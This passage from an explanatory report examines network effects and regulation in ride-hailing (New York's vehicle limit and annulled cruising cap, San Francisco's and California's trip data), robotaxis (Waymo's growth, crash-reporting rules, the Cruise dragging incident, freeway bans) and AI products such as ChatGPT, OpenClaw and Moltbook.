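| August 2018 | The council pauses new vehicle licences, creates the large-company licence and orders a study |
| February 2019 | Minimum pay rules take effect |
| June 2019 | The two agencies publish the study and draft rules |
| 7 August 2019 | The commission adopts a cap on cruising and extends the vehicle pause |
| December 2019 | A judge annuls the cruising cap |
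| February 2020 | The date on which the first stage of the cap was due to start |
| March 2021 | The appeal over the cap ends |

The pause took time to work. The commission issued around 15,000 new licences between August 2018 and May 2019, over 96% of them to drivers who had started their applications before the pause. Owners who might otherwise have let a licence lapse also kept it, because they could no longer count on getting another. The fleet grew by about 5,000 vehicles in the first nine months of the pause.

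### The cruising cap

For the study, consultants built an economic model of the taxi and for-hire trade from millions of trip records. The city also counted for-hire vehicles separately in traffic for the first time and found that they made up nearly 30% of traffic in Manhattan. In the Manhattan core, south of 96th Street, the large companies' cars spent 41% of their time cruising, meaning without a passenger. For an average 20-minute trip, a driver spent about 8 minutes waiting for a request and 5.5 minutes driving to the passenger.

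The agencies then modelled several policies for 2020 and compared each with doing nothing. These are their estimates for the evening peak:

| Policy | Hours driven in the core | Average wait in the core | Average wait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising limited to 31% of driving time | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Vehicle licences held at the August 2018 number | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Both | −24% | +13% | +9% |

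By these estimates, limiting vehicles does little to reduce traffic in the centre and lengthens waits elsewhere, which fits Ghili and Kumar's account of where drivers go when cars are scarce. The estimates are based on the assumptions that companies would comply, that the market would adjust fully, and that demand outside the core would rise by 50% in two years. Growth there had already slowed by the time the agencies reported.

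In August 2019 the commission adopted a cruising cap of 36% from February 2020 and 31% from August 2020. Uber sued, and Justice Lyle Frank of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, annulled the cap on 23 December 2019, before it took effect, in *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn*. Frank accepted that the council had properly given the commission its powers but objected to how the commission had used them.

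His main objection concerned the definition of cruising. The cap counted the time a driver spent on the way to a passenger, although the commission itself blamed congestion on the time spent waiting between trips. In the density loop, removing free cars cuts the waiting time but makes each pickup drive longer, which offsets part of the reduction in the total. The cap would also tend to be harder for a small company to meet, since its cars are further apart.

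Frank also found that the commission had withheld its economic modelling from the companies, had not answered objections from business and community groups, and had barely explained the figure of 31%. Its staff had tested caps of 31%, 26% and 21% without saying where those numbers came from. One coefficient in the model was credited to the wrong source. An earlier report on drivers' pay had set it after consulting Uber's chief economist, who now disputed that the figure was reasonable.

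The commission appealed, but the parties agreed to end the case, and the appeal was withdrawn on 25 March 2021 (*Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission*, Appellate Division, First Department). The city may not have lost much, since Hall's review cites a model in which companies meet a cruising cap by cutting fares in the crowded centre, which attracts more trips and worsens traffic. But the ruling exposed a weakness in New York's preparation. The commission had legal authority and some of the best trip data in the country, but the cap failed because the commission could not justify the number it had chosen.

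The limit on vehicles stayed in place. In October 2019 Frank rejected Uber's challenge to it, as SABC News reported. In 2023 the commission opened an unlimited number of licences for electric cars and received 1,746 applications before a judge stopped it from taking more. Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber, Lyft* (2023) describes the lawsuit, in which drivers argued that the commission had not analysed the plan's effects.

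The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission kept the limit in its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The city then had 103,618 for-hire vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Uber and Lyft, the only companies that still hold the large-company licence, provided 22.1 million trips in December 2025. The average wait in January 2026 was 5.4 minutes, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes recorded since 2018. The severe shortage that the companies had predicted did not occur, although the pandemic makes it hard to isolate the limit's effect.

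### San Francisco: estimating trips from the apps

California's Public Utilities Commission regulates ride-hailing, and cities have no authority over it. Ride-hailing companies have had to send the commission annual reports since 2014, but the cities where most of the trips took place could not see them. Both the companies and the commission refused San Francisco's requests for trip counts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Rides Do Lyft and Uber Give Per Day?*. Uber and Lyft did not want to reveal their market shares, and each could have worked out the other's by subtracting its own trips from a published total.

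The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transport planning agency, got ride-hailing data from researchers at Northeastern University. They collected it from Uber's and Lyft's app interfaces, covering the whole city every five seconds for six weeks in autumn 2016. The agency's *TNCs Today* (2017), which uses California's legal term for ride-hailing companies, transportation network companies, reports that their cars made more than 170,000 trips within the city on a typical weekday. That was about 12 times the number of taxi trips and 15% of all vehicle trips within the city.

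The researchers could not observe these trips directly, so they inferred them from the movements of available cars. This worked only while the companies kept their interfaces open. The method missed trips into and out of the city and gave no information about fares, passengers or the purpose of a trip. Even so, it produced the first comprehensive estimate for San Francisco, published in June 2017, about eight years after app-based rides began in California.

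The authority next asked how much of the city's worsening traffic was due to ride-hailing. KQED's *City Analysis* reported that daily delay, the extra time vehicles spend on the road because of congestion, rose from about 65,000 hours in 2010 to 105,000 in 2016. Researchers entered changes in roads, population and jobs into the authority's travel model, along with the scraped trips and measured travel times. They changed one factor at a time, then simulated 2016 without ride-hailing and calculated ride-hailing's share from the difference between that simulation and the real 2016.

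The San Francisco County Transportation Authority attributed 51% of the increase in traffic delay between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, or roughly 20,000 hours a day. Ride-hailing also accounted for 47% of the increase in miles driven and 55% of the fall in average speed over the same period, by its estimate. Ride-hailing accounted for about 25% of all congestion in 2016.

The estimate depends on how well the model simulates San Francisco without ride-hailing. Uber objected that it neglected tourists and delivery vehicles. Government Technology reported that the authority's study put visitors at less than 5% of travel, which answers the objection about tourists but not the one about delivery vehicles. Studies elsewhere also disagree. Hall cites a 2026 meta-analysis in which estimates of ride-hailing's effect on travel times ranged from a 4.5% fall to a 29% rise, with an average near zero.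 San Francisco's result is plausible for a dense city with many ride-hailing trips, but it is weak evidence about other places.

### What California's reports contained

The companies had been filing reports for years, but the state made them public only from the 2020 reporting year onward. That year ran from September 2019 to August 2020. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority obtained the 2020 reports in February 2022 and audited them. Lyft's public files contained 36% of the required data, and Uber's contained 99.99%.

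Lyft gave two totals for its completed trips in California that differed by 49.7 million, or 81%. Uber's two totals differed by 9.3 million, or 6%. The auditors could not establish how many ride-hailing trips had taken place in the state. Without that number, a regulator cannot tell whether a rise in crashes or complaints means more danger or just more trips. The 2021 reports were more consistent where the authority could check them, but they also contained more redactions.

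The safety figures were even harder to compare. Lyft reported three times as many safety incidents per trip as Uber, and 30 times as many assaults and cases of harassment. The uncertainty in trip totals is too small to explain a 30-fold gap, and Lyft was probably not 30 times as dangerous, since many drivers work for both companies. The authority suspected that the companies were reporting incidents differently. The commission had given examples of what to report for several kinds of data, including collisions and complaints of drunk driving, but had not set requirements.

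The state was also in a dispute with Uber over data on sexual assaults. In December 2019 Uber published its first US safety report, which counted 5,981 reports of sexual assault in 2017 and 2018. The commission demanded details of the cases, including ways to contact the people who had reported them. Uber refused, saying this would violate victims' privacy, and some victims' advocates agreed. An administrative judge at the commission fined the company $59 million in December 2020. The two sides settled in 2021 for about $9 million, and Uber agreed to supply the information in anonymised form.

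Uber counted 3,824 sexual assaults for 2019 and 2020 and 2,717 for 2021 and 2022 in its next two safety reports, for a six-year total of 12,522. The pandemic reduced trips, so the fall in these counts overstates any improvement in safety. The reports also cover only the most serious categories. In August 2025 The New York Times reported from sealed court records that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct in the United States over the same six years. Uber said about three quarters of them concerned less serious behaviour, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. The broader count is about 32 times the narrower one, so a difference in definitions alone could produce a gap as large as the one between Lyft's and Uber's California filings.

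## Robotaxis: from small pilots to half a million rides a week

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest American service is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Passengers use it much as they use Uber, but Waymo owns its cars and has no drivers to attract, so it lacks half of the loop that helped ride-hailing grow. Regulators also started earlier than they did with ride-hailing. California had rules for driverless cars by 2018, and the federal government began collecting crash reports in 2021, when few people had ridden in a robotaxi.

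### The network effects that remain

A denser fleet shortens waits for robotaxis, as it does for Uber. But when one company owns the fleet, each extra rider makes waits slightly longer for everyone else until the company buys more cars. Riders therefore benefit from one another only if the company responds to demand by adding cars.

Owning its fleet also makes it easier for Waymo to launch in a new city, since it can put 200 cars there and run them at a loss until riders come. That loss shrinks as the service grows. In the flat-city example from ride-hailing, a five-minute pickup needs about 400 free cars, however many passengers there are. If another 400 cars are busy, half the fleet is idle, but if 3,600 are busy, only a tenth is. A large service can therefore charge less for the same wait, and lower fares attract more riders. This is an economy of scale, though its effect on growth can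 look much like a network effect.

The second possible network effect comes from data. Waymo's cars share software, so a mistake by one car can help engineers improve them all, and more trips reveal more mistakes. But fixes don't always work. Waymo updated its fleet in June 2026 to stop cars from driving into freeway construction zones, and cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. Shared software also spreads faults. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

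### What Waymo's growth followed

Waymo's public statements give these figures for paid rides:

| Date | Paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 6 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |

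In the critical-mass model, growth speeds up once a network passes its critical mass and slows only as the market fills. Waymo's doubling time has lengthened, although its market is far from full. Half a million rides a week is about a tenth of what Uber and Lyft provide in New York City alone. Since mid-2024, Waymo has added roughly 17,000 to 25,000 weekly rides each month, which is closer to linear than exponential growth.

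The number of rides per car is a more direct test of whether density makes the service more efficient, because cars that spend less time driving to passengers can complete more trips. CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* lists 1,700 cars in California around November 2025, and 800 in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. California alone then accounted for more than a million rides a month, according to CBS News. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that a May 2026 recall covered nearly 3,800 cars.

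| Period | Rides per week | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, California only | About 230,000 | 1,700 | 19 |
| Spring 2026, all cities | 500,000 | About 3,800 | 19 |
| November 2026, all cities | More than 500,000 | 4,488 | At least 16 |

Rides per car did not rise between autumn and spring, which suggests that Waymo grew mainly by adding cars. The comparison is rough, because the fleet counts include cars that were charging or testing, and the dates do not match exactly. Waymo also put some of the new cars in new cities, where density starts low, which could hide gains in older cities. It may have used any gains to shorten waits instead of giving more rides per car.

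Waymo needed permission as well as cars to expand to new cities. It served five cities in late 2025. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 metro areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo then needed the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve a new passenger safety plan, and it requested approval in *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission's staff issued their decision on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's (CPUC, 2026).

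Waymo also raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in early 2026. It buys its own cars, so it needs capital much more than Uber did. Cars, capital and permits explain most of the growth, and the evidence for a strong network effect is thin. Because a company needs a permit before it expands, a regulator has an advantage that New York lacked before 2018.

### California's staged permits

In California, a self-driving car company must first get a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without a driver, and finally a deployment permit before it can charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies hold the first permit, six have received the second and three have received a deployment permit for cars with no human driver. Waymo is the only one of those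 three still carrying passengers.

Under the 2018 rules, companies with testing permits had to send the DMV crash reports and an annual count of miles driven and disengagements (times when the software or the safety driver ended autonomous driving). These duties stopped when a company got a deployment permit. The rules therefore required more data from a company testing ten cars than from one carrying a million passengers a month, although companies kept sending crash reports anyway.

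The DMV published draft changes in August 2024 and finished them on 28 April 2026. In those 20 months Waymo's weekly rides grew about fivefold, which makes its growth a surge even if network effects contributed little. The new rules require companies with either type of permit to report:

- crashes, in the federal format, even if the federal government stops asking for them
- total miles driven
- failures of the driving system
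- each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle

Companies must also report hard braking, which can reveal near misses. The Assembly cites research showing that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause. However, this requirement applies only under testing permits, so the DMV stops receiving this data when a company starts carrying passengers at scale.

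### The federal crash-reporting order

On 29 June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report automated-vehicle crashes. It sent the order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Existing law let NHTSA demand reports from any company, so Congress did not have to act. NHTSA's older reporting system collected death and injury claims every quarter but did not show whether a car was driving itself.

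NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies when the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. For self-driving cars, the deadlines are:

| Type of crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling, or an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
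| Damage probably exceeds $1,000, or is smaller but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025 for three years, so it will lapse in 2028 unless the agency renews it.

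The original order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet that deadline, while the agency's follow-up often began several days later. It also says companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes. A one-day deadline does little good if the agency lacks the staff to act on the reports that quickly. NHTSA estimates that the amended order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

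A larger gap in the order is that NHTSA does not collect the number of cars a company operates or the miles they drive, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges, so it cannot calculate a crash rate from its own data. Automated-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing, but that total is as hard to interpret as the counts in California's ride-hailing reports. Totals from before and after June 2025 also aren't directly comparable, because the $1,000 threshold took effect that month.

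Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, the written account of what happened, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended. Without these, an outside researcher can count crashes but may not be able to work out their causes.

The order also covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, passes a stopped school bus or drives through roadworks without hitting anything. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that self-driving companies had to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA can investigate these events, but it has to learn about them some other way.

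### What a pilot can prove

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car had exactly that fatality rate, r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

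n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r ≈ 275 million miles

By the same method, the number of miles a company needs rises to about 435 million if one person dies and 578 million if two do.

California's new rules require 50,000 miles with a safety driver before an ordinary car can move to the next stage, which is one 5,500th of the RAND figure. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a pilot can measure them sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. These rates give the expected numbers at different distances:

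| Miles driven | Crashes at the human rate | Crashes at Waymo's rate | Deaths at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 1 million | 4 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 9 million | 37 | 12 | 0.1 |
| 50 million | 203 | 64 | 0.5 |
| 270 million | 1,096 | 346 | 2.9 |

A car that crashed as often as human drivers would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. A pilot of that length can reveal serious faults, but finishing it without a crash is little evidence that the car is safer than human drivers. After a few million miles, the difference between the car's crash rate and that of human drivers becomes clear, but deaths are still too rare to measure. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), all the companies testing in the state together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Human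 drivers would cause about a tenth of a death over that distance.

Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries, than comparable human drivers (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The independent IIHS study found a smaller but still large difference, 68%, over about 50 million miles. The two analyses used different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

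The advantage also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that IIHS found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception. A good record in one city is therefore limited evidence of how the vehicles will perform in another.

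The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total falls just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, which assumes no deaths. The Assembly counted two deaths in crashes that automated-vehicle companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021. Waymo has been in at least one fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The robotaxi did not cause that death, but the human fatality rate also includes deaths that other drivers caused. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average human driver, they would still have had about a 44% chance of two or fewer deaths over 270 million miles.

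The calculation also assumes the car stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo's passengers have been able to use freeways only since November 2025, with pauses, so the overall average is weak evidence about freeway safety.

Crash rates also depend on how exposure is measured. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. The rest included testing and driving to pickups. Crashes per mile measure how safe the cars are to share a road with, while crashes per passenger trip measure the risk the service creates for each journey it provides.

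### Cruise and the missing video

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only legal power was to suspend or revoke a permit, but it negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

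On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise met with the DMV the next day, and the department later said that the video it saw ended before the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within the one-day deadline, but its early reports also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

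Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

### Stopped cars and closed lanes

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

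California had already passed a law in 2024 requiring robotaxi companies to have an emergency phone line. The detailed rule, which requires staff to answer within 30 seconds, took effect on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the power cut. The DMV learned about stopped cars only from social media and the news, because its rules did not yet require companies to report them.

Three other Waymo failures show how quickly recalls and restrictions can follow an event:

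| Event | Company's recall | Fix or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A Waymo passes a stopped school bus, 22 September 2025 | Report filed on day 79 | New software installed before the report |
| A Waymo enters a closed freeway construction zone in Phoenix, 11 April 2026 | Decision on day 58 | All driverless cars updated by day 79 |
| Three Waymos enter a construction closure near San Francisco, 5 November 2026 | Report filed on day 14 | State bars Waymo from freeways on day 6 |

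The dates for the first two recalls come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Neither fix ended the problem. NHTSA is investigating the school-bus update because most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). After six construction-zone incidents in Phoenix in April, seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo then paused freeway trips and changed its software, but it recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

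The California DMV issued its order on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. The DMV cited the closure on 5 November and an incident the next day in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, so the federal order would not have required a report on the closed-lane incidents.

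The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city service because the April 2026 rules let it limit where and when a company operates and how many cars it runs. In 2023, it had to negotiate a partial restriction with Cruise. Before Waymo can return to freeways, it has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV's authority covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

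Waymo filed its two November recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and the company had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that problem by the end of the month and kept its cars off freeways as a temporary remedy.

Since January 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the law sets no specific penalty. The DMV therefore depends on companies to report their own violations, as it depended on Cruise for the video.

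## Chatbots and AI agents: which surges network effects drove

A person can get a useful answer from a chatbot even if nobody else uses it, so a chatbot has little direct network effect. AI agents carry out tasks for their users, such as sending email or buying things, and their usefulness may depend more on other people. An agent can work alone, but agents can also interact with one another, and outside developers write add-ons for them.

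### Possible loops in generative AI

| Loop | How growth could lead to more growth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Each agent has more agents to trade or share information with | Weak |
| Complements | More users attract developers, whose add-ons attract more users | Moderate for one agent, weak for chatbots |
| User data | The company learns from conversations and improves the product | Weak |
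| Social proof | People start because classmates or colleagues have | Correlations only |

*Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes network effects as weaker for AI models than for social media. It names data feedback loops and user inertia as other forces that could leave a few companies in control of the market. The article also contains evidence against a strong data loop. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. If conversations with users gave the early leader a decisive advantage, so many rivals should not have caught up so quickly. However, the comparison is with OpenAI's original 2023 model, and the company had released seven updates since then.

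Inertia helps a company keep its users, because people who have learned one system find it hard to switch. Unlike a network effect, it does not make the product more useful to anyone else.

Social proof is hard to measure because of the reflection problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether students copy their friends or have friends with similar habits. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed 474 students at an American liberal arts college. On average, they guessed that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62% of them used it at least occasionally themselves. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates. The survey results don't show whether copying caused this pattern, and copying alone would not be a network effect.

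Researchers have come closer to testing for a network effect in workplaces. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, that compared workers by the share of their close colleagues who had access to it. The dividing line between the high and low groups was only 11.9%, and even in the high group an average of 37% of close colleagues had access. The researchers warn that the experiment may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams. It would have missed a benefit that appears only when most of a team uses the tool.

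The type of job is a better-documented cause. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that people used generative AI more in occupations where it could help with more of the work. The pattern held after controlling for workers' skills, computer use, industry and employer characteristics. But people in the same occupation may also influence one another, so the result does not rule out peer effects.

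### ChatGPT, from November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, reports that a million people signed up within five days. Together with The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, that article gives these later milestones:

| Date | Weekly users | Doubling time since the previous date |
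|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 9 months |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 7 months |
| February 2026 | 900 million | More than 2 years |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | About 3 years |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 6 months |

ChatGPT still had just over 1.2 billion weekly active users in early December 2026, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg.

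ChatGPT grew fastest at the very start, when a new user had almost nobody to share it with, so its growth does not look like that of a product approaching critical mass.

The slowdown in the winter of 2025–26 also fits poorly with a strong network effect. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that target by about eight months, a delay 문 attributes to competition from Google and Anthropic. If people valued ChatGPT mainly for its other users, a better model from a smaller rival would not easily have drawn them away. Yet The News in Data cites an estimate that the mobile app of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, doubling about every three months.

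ChatGPT then gained 200 million users in two months, according to an OpenAI product lead cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The rise followed the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, in early July 2026, so a better product may explain it. A change in counting may also explain part of it. OpenAI described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that the billion active users the company announced on 31 July did include them.

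Add-ons are the most plausible source of a network effect for ChatGPT, but OpenAI didn't open the chatbot to outside plug-ins until March 2023, when ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users. OpenAI withdrew the plug-ins in April 2024 in favour of customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. Weekly users still doubled between November 2023 and August 2024. This is only modest evidence that the add-ons' network effect was weak, because the customised versions preserved some of that effect.

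ChatGPT was free and immediately useful, and people heard about it from one another and from the news. Those facts are enough to explain its surge, and network effects played at most a small part.

Other companies' chatbots show how distribution can speed adoption. By Meta's own count, its assistant, Meta AI, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users. Google's Gemini took about 41 months. Both companies put their assistants inside products that billions of people already used, such as WhatsApp and Android phones. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports that the research firm Sensor Tower gives ChatGPT the record, probably because it counts users differently. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google announced 900 million.

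### OpenClaw, January 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025 and later renamed it several times. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, connects to a language model of the user's choice, and can read files, send messages and use online accounts. *Agents Unleashed* traces its sudden rise to a post on Hacker News, a technology news site, in late January 2026.

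OpenClaw gained more than 85,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, according to *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), which the security company Palo Alto Networks first published on 29 January. OpenClaw had passed 145,000 stars by early February, according to Fortune (2026), and 360,000 by April, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies AI agents.

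Stars are a poor measure of use. People can give one with a click without ever installing the software. Those who try an agent briefly and then delete it usually leave their star in place, so the total can keep rising even if use falls. *ASTELD* links stars to a project's accessibility and its potential to go viral. It found that OpenClaw had no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The 180 or so start-ups built around it earned about $320,000 a month in total, an average of less than $2,000 each.

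Downloads are a closer measure of use but still unreliable. In *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's data protection office estimated that there were 300,000 to 400,000 users in early February, based on a total of about 377,000 downloads. That assumes roughly one download per person, but automated systems often download the same code repeatedly.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of add-ons for research agents, shows how far download counts can overstate the number of users. Over two weeks in August 2026, GitHub recorded 161,210 copies of the library, made by only 15,682 distinct accounts or machines, or about ten copies each. At the same rate, 377,000 downloads of OpenClaw would mean about 37,000 users. This is only an illustration, because the two kinds of download are not the same. *Agents Unleashed*, however, describes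 "millions of installations" within days, so estimates of OpenClaw's early use could differ by a factor of more than 50.

*ASTELD* reports that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies by April. Those figures suggest that it kept growing after the first burst, but one of them may be wrong, because six users per copy would be a lot for a personal assistant.

OpenClaw is the best candidate for a complements loop. Developers write "skills", each of which teaches the agent a new task, and share them in a public directory called ClawHub. *Agents Unleashed* describes hundreds of skills there around the time of the surge, and *ASTELD* counted more than 40,000 in April. *After the Party* (2026) found that the directory grew by 95% over a 91-day period.

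The same study has evidence against a strong loop. Downloads stayed concentrated in a few skills, so most new ones probably did little for a typical user. Work on OpenClaw's own code rose from 2,151 changes in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell by more than half in June. Malware also made the directory worse. Researchers had found it in about 12% of skills, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most skills rely on open-source programs and public services, many of which other agents can also use. That weakens the loop for OpenClaw in particular, much as drivers who use two ride-hailing apps weaken it for Uber.

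Network effects partly drove OpenClaw's growth. They cannot explain its growth in the first week, when its skills directory was small and curiosity about the software was high. They probably helped to keep developers and users interested in the following months, though there is better evidence on the supply of skills than on their value to users. Distribution also helped, as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu quickly began renting out servers that could run OpenClaw, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*.

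### Moltbook, January–February 2026

Moltbook is a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 27 January 2026 for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. Agents write posts, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. A site like this should have a direct network effect, because an agent that posts there needs other agents to respond.

On 30 January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the number of Moltbook accounts at 150,000, in a post quoted in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026). Within a few days, the site claimed 1.5 million. Its homepage later showed more than 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

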